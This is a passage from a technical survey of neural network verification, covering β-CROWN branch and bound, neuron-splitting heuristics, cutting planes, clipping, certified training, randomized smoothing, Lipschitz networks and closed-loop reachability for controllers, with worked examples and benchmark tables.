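The verifier can also use multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. If another neuron in the network has the sum x1 + x2 − 1, a case in which the first neuron is inactive and this one is active requires x1 + x2 to be both at most 0 and at least 1. The terms −β·(x1 + x2) and β·(x1 + x2 − 1) add up to −β, so raising β lowers the upper bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect these cases, so CROWN with branch and bound is complete only if a linear-programming solver checks for them. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete.

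They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a time limit of one hour. The table shows average results for the Base network. The branch-and-bound methods in the first and last rows use the same rule for choosing neurons.

| Bounding method | Time (seconds) | Branches | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
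| β-CROWN | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |

β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the linear-programming method in a tenth of the time. That is less than half a millisecond per branch, compared with more than two seconds. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because β-CROWN can bound many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. On this network, then, speed mattered more than keeping the number of branches low. On the network called Deep, the average time fell from 2,750 seconds to 6, and the number of branches also fell, from 401 to 205.

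The search is useful even when it stops early, since the worst bound among the remaining subproblems is valid for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, used in this way, with PRIMA, which applies joint constraints to groups of neurons. On a small convolutional MNIST network, single-neuron bounds proved robustness for 15.8 per cent of the images, PRIMA for 59.8 per cent in an average of 42 seconds, and β-CROWN for 72.7 per cent in 7 seconds. Attacks put the upper limit for any verifier at 73.2 per cent. On this network, splitting with loose but fast bounds worked better than tightening the relaxation without splitting.

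### Choosing the neuron

A poor split near the top of the tree can double the remaining work, because the verifier has to repeat much the same reasoning in both cases. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that would result from splitting each one, and chooses the neuron with the best result. In the β-CROWN experiment on the Base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds.

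Davis and colleagues look further ahead. At the top levels of the tree, their method simulates a split on each of 10 or 15 candidates, then a further split in each of the resulting cases. In Marabou, it scores a candidate by how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilizes a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split with nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split with five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because making only one case easier leaves the other nearly as hard as before. The simulation can also show that some neurons never need splitting, because a neuron that is active in both cases of a simulated split is active throughout the subproblem.

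The gains from lookahead were uneven. On 235 problems whose specifications describe patterns of active neurons, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 without lookahead and 47 with it. On 2,000 MNIST problems, the number rose only from 1,082 to 1,101. Changing the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number of activation-pattern problems solved from 47 to 36, so part of the gain there may be luck. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 problems and FSB solved 617, although lookahead was 15 to 24 per cent faster on properties that needed the full search. Lookahead helps mainly on hard problems. It reduced the time for one of them from 538 seconds to 66, but increased the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

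*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, another proposal from 2026, uses the failed counterexample. It criticizes existing rules for judging a neuron by its overall uncertainty rather than by the error it causes at the input where the current proof fails. It compares a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 18 with one whose input lies between −4 and 4, both with the same influence on the output. The first looks more important because its range is wider, and its triangle has more than twice the area. But if the narrower neuron's input is 0 at the point of failure, its relaxation is wrong by 2 there, whereas the wider neuron's relaxation is never wrong by more than 1.8. Splitting the narrower neuron therefore removes more of the error that blocks the proof.

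### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

Cutting planes, or cuts, can make some splits unnecessary. In the running example, the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 proves the property without any split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that ordinary mixed-integer solvers could quickly solve, sometimes without splitting, some problems on which the best specialized verifiers ran out of time (*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, 2022). They attributed this to the solvers' cuts, which bound-propagation methods could not yet use in general form.

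GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. A cut may involve neurons from any layers, as well as the variables that indicate whether a ReLU is active. A mixed-integer solver, with its own splitting switched off, generates the cuts on CPUs while branch and bound runs on a GPU. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

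Mixed-integer solvers struggle with large networks, which limits this source of cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that make neuron 5 active and neuron 9 inactive. If a5 and a9 are 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the inequality a5 ≤ a9 excludes exactly that combination, and the verifier can add it to the relaxation in the rest of the tree. Unlike an ordinary cut, this one may exclude inputs that the network can receive, but the verifier has already proved the property for them.

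The next table shows the percentage of properties each method verified in the experiments in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows the highest percentage any verifier could reach, given the known counterexamples.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained network | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
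| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | no result | 60.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | no result | 69.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped most on oval22, where BICCOS needed an average of 32 seconds per verified property and GCP-CROWN needed 64. On the two large benchmarks at the bottom, BICCOS verified only one or two more properties per hundred.

NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, applies the same idea using logic. Ladner and colleagues describe it as combining bound-based reasoning with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When the solver finds that a combination of choices is impossible, it records a clause that rules out that combination everywhere. For the combination above, with neuron 5 active and neuron 9 inactive, the clause would be "neuron 5 is inactive or neuron 9 is active". If the search later assumes that neuron 5 is active,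 the clause forces neuron 9 to be active too, which saves a split. Reluplex already used the reason for a contradiction to undo several splits together, but a learned clause also rules out the same combination in distant parts of the tree.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails on a whole region may still prove the property on part of it, as y ≤ x1 + 2 does in the running example. Only the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 remains to be proved. On that strip both neurons' inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, and recomputing the triangles gives

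y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property with two bound calculations and no split. Zhou and colleagues call the step "clipping". They apply it throughout the search, using constraints the verifier has already computed from either the output bound or neuron splits.

Clipping has two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input region to the smallest box that contains everything still unproved, then updates all the neurons' limits for that box. This takes very little computation but sometimes doesn't shrink the region at all. For example, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half the square, but the smallest box around the remaining half is the whole square. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's limits by finding the best multiplier, as in the β-CROWN example, where the limit on x1 + 2·x2 fell from 3 to 1. With one constraint there is only one multiplier,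 and sorting a list of candidate values gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three benchmarks with few inputs, where α,β-CROWN splits input ranges. The table shows the number of subproblems in millions and, in brackets, the total time in seconds.

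| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of learned controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 (115) | 92.4 (99) | 5.3 (84) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 (281) | 3.1 (151) | 1.5 (169) |
| Networks inside computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 (1,581) | 2.7 (1,194) | 2.1 (2,846) |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but each one took longer, so the number of subproblems is a poor guide to running time when methods do different amounts of work on each. On the controller benchmark, it cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only about a quarter, and on nn4sys it was slower than no clipping. In its entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team had reported savings of more than half in both size and time for this type of property.

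On harder problems, the extra work reduced the total running time. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after more than a billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, and the other two methods did not finish. Clipping also helps with neuron splitting. Adding it to BICCOS raised the share of verified properties from 60.5 to 65.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 69 to 72 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

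### Activation functions without a corner

The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, where its two straight pieces meet. A smooth function has no such point, and its relaxation is still inexact after a split. Suppose a network squares a value z between 0 and 1. The tightest upper line is z, which is too high by up to 0.25. Splitting at 0.5 reduces the largest error to 0.0625 in each half, and every further halving divides it by four, but the error never reaches zero. Branch and bound on such networks can prove many properties that a single relaxation cannot, but a finite number of neuron splits is no longer guaranteed to settle every property.

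The position of the split also matters. For tanh on a range from 0 to 10, a split at the midpoint leaves nearly all the curvature in the lower half, because the function is almost flat above 3. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that calculates good splitting points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table for the verifier to look up. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the benefit of each split from linear bounds it has already computed. It also handles calculations that are not ordinary neural networks, such as the equations of alternating-current power flow, which grid operators use to plan how much each generator should produce.

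GenBaB makes neuron splitting possible in transformers, whose softmax and multiplication steps are not piecewise linear. Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on small vision transformers with about 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. Clipping raised the share of properties the verifier proved from 59 to 61 per cent, cut the average time per property from 22 seconds to 11, and reduced the number of subproblems by nearly 45 per cent. No counterexample was known for any of the remaining 39 per cent, so many of those properties may be true but too hard to prove.

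## Training networks that can be verified

A network can withstand strong attacks and still be nearly impossible to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives an example of a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, trained adversarially, which means that it was attacked as it learned and taught to classify the attacked images correctly. The network classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly. At an L∞ radius of 2/255, its predictions on 73.3 per cent withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. A network of the same shape, trained to be easier to verify, resisted attack on 70.7 per cent of the test images, and the verifier proved robustness for 64.4 per cent of the same 500.

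The adversarially trained network may well be robust on most of those images, but the verifier cannot finish because the network has too many unstable neurons or its relaxations are too loose. Training against attacks does little to change that. Certified training addresses the problem by adding a bound on the worst-case loss to the training objective.

### A bound inside the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when wrong classes score well. Most classifiers use cross-entropy. If c is the correct class and m_j = f_c − f_j is its lead over class j, the loss is

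L = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), summed over every other class j.

A robust network should have a low loss even at the worst input in the ball, but finding that input is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the worst input an attack can find, so its loss, L_adv, is never higher than the true worst-case loss. Certified training replaces each lead m_j with a lower bound from a relaxation. The resulting loss, L_ver, is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

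In the running example, with radius 1 around (0, 0), the losses are:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

An attack that gets stuck where B's score is flat returns 0.08. With two classes, an L_ver below log 2 (about 0.69) means the margin is positive throughout the ball, so the relaxation proves robustness.

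Training can lower the bound by changing the weight on x2. If that weight is v, B's score is y = ReLU(x1 + v·x2) + ReLU(x1 − v·x2), with v = 1 in the original network. For any v between 0 and 1, the highest value of y on the square is still 2, but the interval bound is 2 + 2v and the triangle bound is 2 + v. Training on the interval bound therefore reduces v, and once v is below 0.25, the interval bound is enough to prove that y stays under 2.5. Adversarial training does not reduce v, because v cancels out at the worst inputs, where x1 = 1 and both neurons are active. The resulting network is just as robust but harder to verify.

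At (0, 1), B's score equals v, so a network with a small v can hardly respond to x2. If the task depends on x2, the change makes the network less accurate. The same trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness appears in all the results below.

### From convex bounds to intervals

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks in this way in 2018, using the fast dual bound described earlier. Training needs a new bound for every image at every step, so solving a linear program each time is impractical, but the dual bound takes only one backward pass. This training nearly closed the gap between relaxations and exact solving in the tests by Salman and colleagues.

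Sven Gowal, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP) instead, which is cheaper still. Intervals are so wide on an untrained network that training on them from the start tends to fail. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the remedy. The radius grows gradually from zero, over hundreds of passes through the data, while the loss

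κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver

shifts from ordinary to certified training as κ falls from 1 to 0. In 2021 Shi and others shortened this phase by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast from layer to layer.

The 2019 symposium covered training in its first session. AAAI lists an opening invited talk by Suman Jana, "Scalable Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks". That afternoon Sumeet Singh, Gamaleldin Elsayed, Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Marco Pavone presented "Designing Robust Margin Neural Networks using Convex Relaxations". The two ingredients of certified training, the margin and a relaxation that bounds it, both appear in that title.

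### Why looser bounds can train better

One would expect a tighter bound to give a better network, because it penalizes the network less for errors that exist only in the relaxation. On CIFAR-10 the opposite happened. CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bound for the output, yet its networks had lower certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. De Palma collected the best published results for both methods:

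| Data and L∞ radius | Certified, IBP | Certified, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 32.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 19.8% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Intervals are therefore not always better, and some of their advantage may come from tuning. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned all the methods with the same automated search, CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose by nearly six percentage points over the best earlier result. Still, the leading methods all use intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite two explanations in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

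Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU can cause such a discontinuity. In the running example, the second neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, exactly where the rule switches between slopes 0 and 1. If the neuron's bias is slightly negative, the lower line has slope 0 and the bound on h1 − h2 is about 2. If the bias is slightly positive, the line has slope 1 and the bound jumps to about 3. Training moves weights in small steps according to the slope of the loss, which does not indicate that a jump is near. The interval bound on h1 − h2 is about 2 in both cases and changes smoothly.

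The other explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that training on intervals produces networks on which intervals are tight, whereas training on other relaxations does not. The reduction of v above is an example. A bound's looseness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor predictor of its looseness on a network trained to minimize that bound.

Researchers are still working on tight relaxations. De Palma points to evidence that networks trained with them can represent more functions, and to attempts to make the relaxations usable by smoothing the loss.

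### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training makes networks easy to verify but costs a great deal of accuracy. Since about 2020, researchers have combined it with adversarial training. The simplest combination, MTL-IBP, minimizes

L_MTL-IBP = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. In the running example, an attack that finds the worst case gives L_adv = 0.47, and interval bounds give L_ver = 1.70, so α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.09. SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds over a smaller box inside the ball, around the input that the attack found.

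The mixed loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable because a complete verifier checks the network after training. Training only has to produce a network that branch and bound can verify.

The best weight on the interval term, α, can be tiny. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply as the network became too hard to verify.

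Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma trains the new network both to match the teacher's values just before the last layer and to minimize a mixed loss. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised ordinary accuracy from 41.3 to 43.9 per cent and certified accuracy from 26.5 to 27.6 per cent. Certified accuracy was lower with an ordinarily trained teacher than with no teacher.

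Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities as the target for attacked images. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the new network's target is a lead of log 8, or about 2.1, over that class. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling however large the lead becomes. They suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. None of the teachers could be verified on any of its first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, but the networks trained from them reached 65.1 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

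Certified training also helps outside image classification. For a simulated quadrotor, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Recent figures for MTL-IBP come from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed for the 2026 verifiers' competition. Its networks are versions of CNN-7, which *CTBENCH* (2024) describes as seven convolutional and linear layers, all but the last followed by normalization and a ReLU. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The last column below is the certified share plus the timeouts, which is the highest certified accuracy any verifier could reach.

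| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
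| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper limit, so it may be the more robust of the two, but the verifier timed out on too many images to tell. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks timed out. Those tasks alone would take about 35 days to run one after another. The benchmark contains 60 of the 60,000 tasks, 18 of which timed out.

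At 8/255, by contrast, faster verification would hardly help. Even if every timed-out case were robust, the standard CNN-7 would be verified on less than 37 per cent of the images, because it misclassifies 43 per cent of them and most of the other unverified images have counterexamples.

Training for provable robustness greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Classifiers have exceeded 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 since about 2020, but with bigger networks and pretraining on other images. A fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed. Melis and colleagues trained a CNN-7 to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on unaltered images only, and it reached 89.9 per cent. Provably robust networks score about 6 points lower at 2/255 and about 33 points lower at 8/255. However, the imitator was much easier to attack, and AutoAttack at 2/255 left only 30.7 per cent of its predictions correct.

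At radius 2/255, the certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent in the table is slightly higher than the 65.08 per cent that Melis and colleagues present as the state of the art. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues report 35.84 per cent, the highest of the results for ReLU networks. SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, has a higher certified accuracy at that radius, 40.39 per cent, with a standard accuracy of 54.84 per cent. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, De Palma's method averaged 14.1 per cent certified and 28.6 per cent standard accuracy at radius 1/255.

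Since the interval-trained networks in the earlier table, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about ten percentage points at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but by less than one point at 8/255 for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at those radii.

Many published figures are also somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose settings such as α by trying them on the test images and keeping those that score best. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. De Palma and others tune on the test images so that their results are comparable with earlier ones. This distorts the ranking of methods less than it distorts the figures.

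A trained network classifies a new photograph at the usual speed, but proving that the answer is robust requires running the verifier again. On a graphics processor, De Palma's verification times on CIFAR-10 average about 11 seconds per image at 2/255 and about 1 second at 8/255. Verifying a test set can take much longer than training. At 2/255, his CIFAR-10 network took under five hours to train and about 30 hours to verify, and the ImageNet network took four days to train and two weeks to verify.

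Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos want certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify. They found that reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the time needed to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same settings still came out best.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that wins most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner cannot change within an L2 distance of

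R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from bounding how fast the probabilities can change. Moving the input by a distance d shifts every noisy copy by d. The worst case is a network whose classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to that movement. Then A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). They become equal when d = R, and in the example above both are then 0.5.

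In the running example at (0, 0), if inputs may leave the square, adding noise with σ = 0.5 results in class B about 0.6 per cent of the time. This gives a guaranteed radius of R ≈ 1.25, almost exactly the distance at which the classes tie, because the boundary near (0, 0) is flat. If the boundary were more curved, the guaranteed radius would usually be smaller than the true one.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote and does not cover the original network on its own. It is also statistical, because nobody knows pA exactly and the method has to estimate it from samples. Suppose every noisy copy gets class A and we accept one chance in a thousand of being wrong. If pA were below 0.933, a hundred unanimous votes would occur with probability below 0.001, so we can only claim that pA is at least 0.933. Even perfect agreement therefore limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, and pB taken as 1 −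 pA, the limits are:

| Noisy copies, all class A | Guaranteed pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

An L2 ball must have a radius of 1.74 to cover an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying that radius would take more than 27,000 noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize.

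Smoothing can produce uninformative results when it uses few noisy copies of each image. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) used smoothing in classifiers that return a set of classes chosen to contain the right one with a stated probability. With 64 noisy copies per image, a CIFAR-10 network returned all ten classes for every test image, even though it had been trained on noisy images.

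In exchange, smoothing requires almost nothing of the network except that it can be run. The number of layers or unstable neurons affects only how long each run takes. Smoothing can therefore be applied to networks far too large for branch and bound, if the user can run the network thousands of times for each certified answer. *Position* (2025) notes that bound-based methods could until recently handle only a narrow range of architectures.

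### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A Lipschitz bound gives a certificate without sampling or search. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its vector of scores never moves further in L2 distance than the input does. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 times the distance the input moves, so the prediction holds at any L2 radius below the margin divided by √2. A margin of 1, for example, certifies a radius of about 0.71. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate requires only a single forward pass, which the network already needs to make its prediction.

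A good limit is hard to obtain. Multiplying the limits of all the layers always gives a valid one, but it may be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave the input unchanged. On an ordinarily trained network with many layers, such overestimates can make the certified radius too small to be useful.

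Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs and preserve every distance. These matrices treat all directions equally, so the layers' limits multiply without this loss. In the running example, the weights that compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 form an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. Adding the two hidden values contributes another factor of √2, so the product for B's score is 2, which is the exact limit and again certifies the full radius of 1.25 at (0, 0).

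The activation function must not enlarge distances either. ReLU meets this condition but discards information by turning negative values into zero. Other choices, such as taking absolute values or sorting the neurons' values, discard less.

The certificate holds for every input the network receives in use, with no chance of sampling error. However, the Lipschitz restriction applies everywhere, including regions where a steeper function would do no harm. SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz under L∞, has the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 1/255, though, its certified accuracy is 18.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 9.5 per cent on the reduced ImageNet, below the best ReLU networks.

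Lipschitz networks for L2 distances have recently become much larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters for ImageNet. Training keeps the weight matrices exactly orthogonal at every update. Instead of convolution, the network uses shifts to move information between neighbouring parts of the image, and a shift cannot increase distances. They report certified accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1. A change of size 1 in L2 distance could shift every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

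## Networks that steer a physical system

The guarantees described so far concern a single output of a network. When a network steers an aircraft or a car, each output changes the next input, so safety depends on the whole sequence of outputs. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties requires that a collision-avoidance network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead. A network that satisfies this property could still keep alternating between advising a left turn and a right turn, and the aircraft would then fly almost straight towards the intruder. Conversely, a poor output may do no harm if the next one corrects it.

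A network and the system it controls (the plant) form a closed loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step of such a loop as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ.

Here x is the current state, for example a position and a speed, and F(x) is how fast the state would change without control. The network's output is u(x), and B converts it into its effect on the state. The disturbance e, such as wind, can take any value within stated limits. The length of the step is δ. A common specification, called reach-avoid, requires every run from a given set of starting states to eventually enter a goal region and never enter an unsafe one.

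### One time step, and then many

The network in the running example can control a cart. Suppose the cart is x1 metres to the right of a mark, x2 is always 0, and the cart moves left by a quarter of y at each step. When the cart is to the right of the mark, y equals 2·x1, so each step halves its distance from the mark. The task is to prove that a cart starting between 0.4 and 0.6 metres to the right of the mark never hits a wall 0.2 metres to the left of it.

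Closed-loop reachability analysis computes a set of possible states for each time step:

1. Start from the current set, here x1 between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using any of the methods from earlier sections. Here y lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Apply the plant's equations to both sets. The lowest next position is 0.4 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.1, and the highest is 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.
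4. Check the new set against the unsafe region, then start again from the new set.

| Step | True positions | Computed positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.1 to 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.075 | −0.275 to 0.35 |

After three steps the computed set extends past the wall, although the real cart never reaches the mark. The error arises because the analysis combines the leftmost position with the strongest push to the left, which the network gives only at the rightmost position. Each later step starts from a set that is already too large, so the errors accumulate. A perfect verifier for the network alone would not prevent this, because the bounds on the network's output were already exact at every step.

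Boxes cause a further error, called wrapping, when the plant's motion rotates the set of states. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If the square turns by 45 degrees at every step, after eight steps it is back in its original orientation, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the square.

Splitting the starting set reduces these errors. Analyzing 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 separately puts the cart's next position between 0.15 and 0.35 instead of between 0.1 and 0.4. Tracking how the output depends on the state helps more. Substituting y = 2·x1 into the cart's equation gives 0.5·x1, so the exact range is 0.2 to 0.3.

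### Star sets

According to AAAI, Weiming Xiang, Xiaodong Yang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson presented "Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems" on the second day of the 2019 symposium. Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University develops NNV, a tool that represents sets of states as star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its multipliers (the symbols e1, e2 and so on) must also satisfy linear constraints.

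With these constraints, NNV can handle ReLUs exactly. For the square in the running example, let x1 = a and x2 = b. The first ReLU divides the star into two. One has the added constraint a + b ≥ 0 and h1 = a + b, and the other has a + b ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. The second ReLU divides each of these again, and a linear program on each of the four stars gives the exact maximum of y, which is 2. The exact method can also return the complete set of inputs that violate a property. But the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron, so NNV can instead keep a single star and relax the ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues report that for the verifiers' competition, NNV tries such relaxations first and uses the exact method only if they fail.

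In a closed loop, the state and the network's output can share multipliers. The cart's starting position is 0.5 + 0.1·a, and the output is 1 + 0.2·a, where a is the same multiplier in both and lies between -1 and 1. The next position is then 0.25 + 0.05·a, which ranges exactly from 0.2 to 0.3. This works as long as the plant's equations are linear.

### Verisig: a network as differential equations

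Most physical systems obey nonlinear differential equations, for which engineers already had reachability tools. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) translated the network into differential equations too, so that one of these tools could analyse the network and the physical system together.

Their method applies to networks with the sigmoid activation function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is σ·(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(t·z), where t is an artificial time. At t = 0, g is 0.5 whatever z is, and at t = 1 it is σ(z), the neuron's output. In between, it follows the equation

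dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g).

For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2). Solving the equation over one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's exact output.

The layers have to run one after another, so Verisig uses a hybrid system, a model that jumps between modes with different differential equations. Each layer has its own mode. All the neurons in a layer start at 0.5 and evolve until t = 1. The system then computes the next layer's weighted sums, resets the neurons to 0.5 and jumps to the next mode. The existing tool Flow* encloses the reachable states in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval. Unlike boxes, the polynomials preserve information about how later states depend on the starting state.

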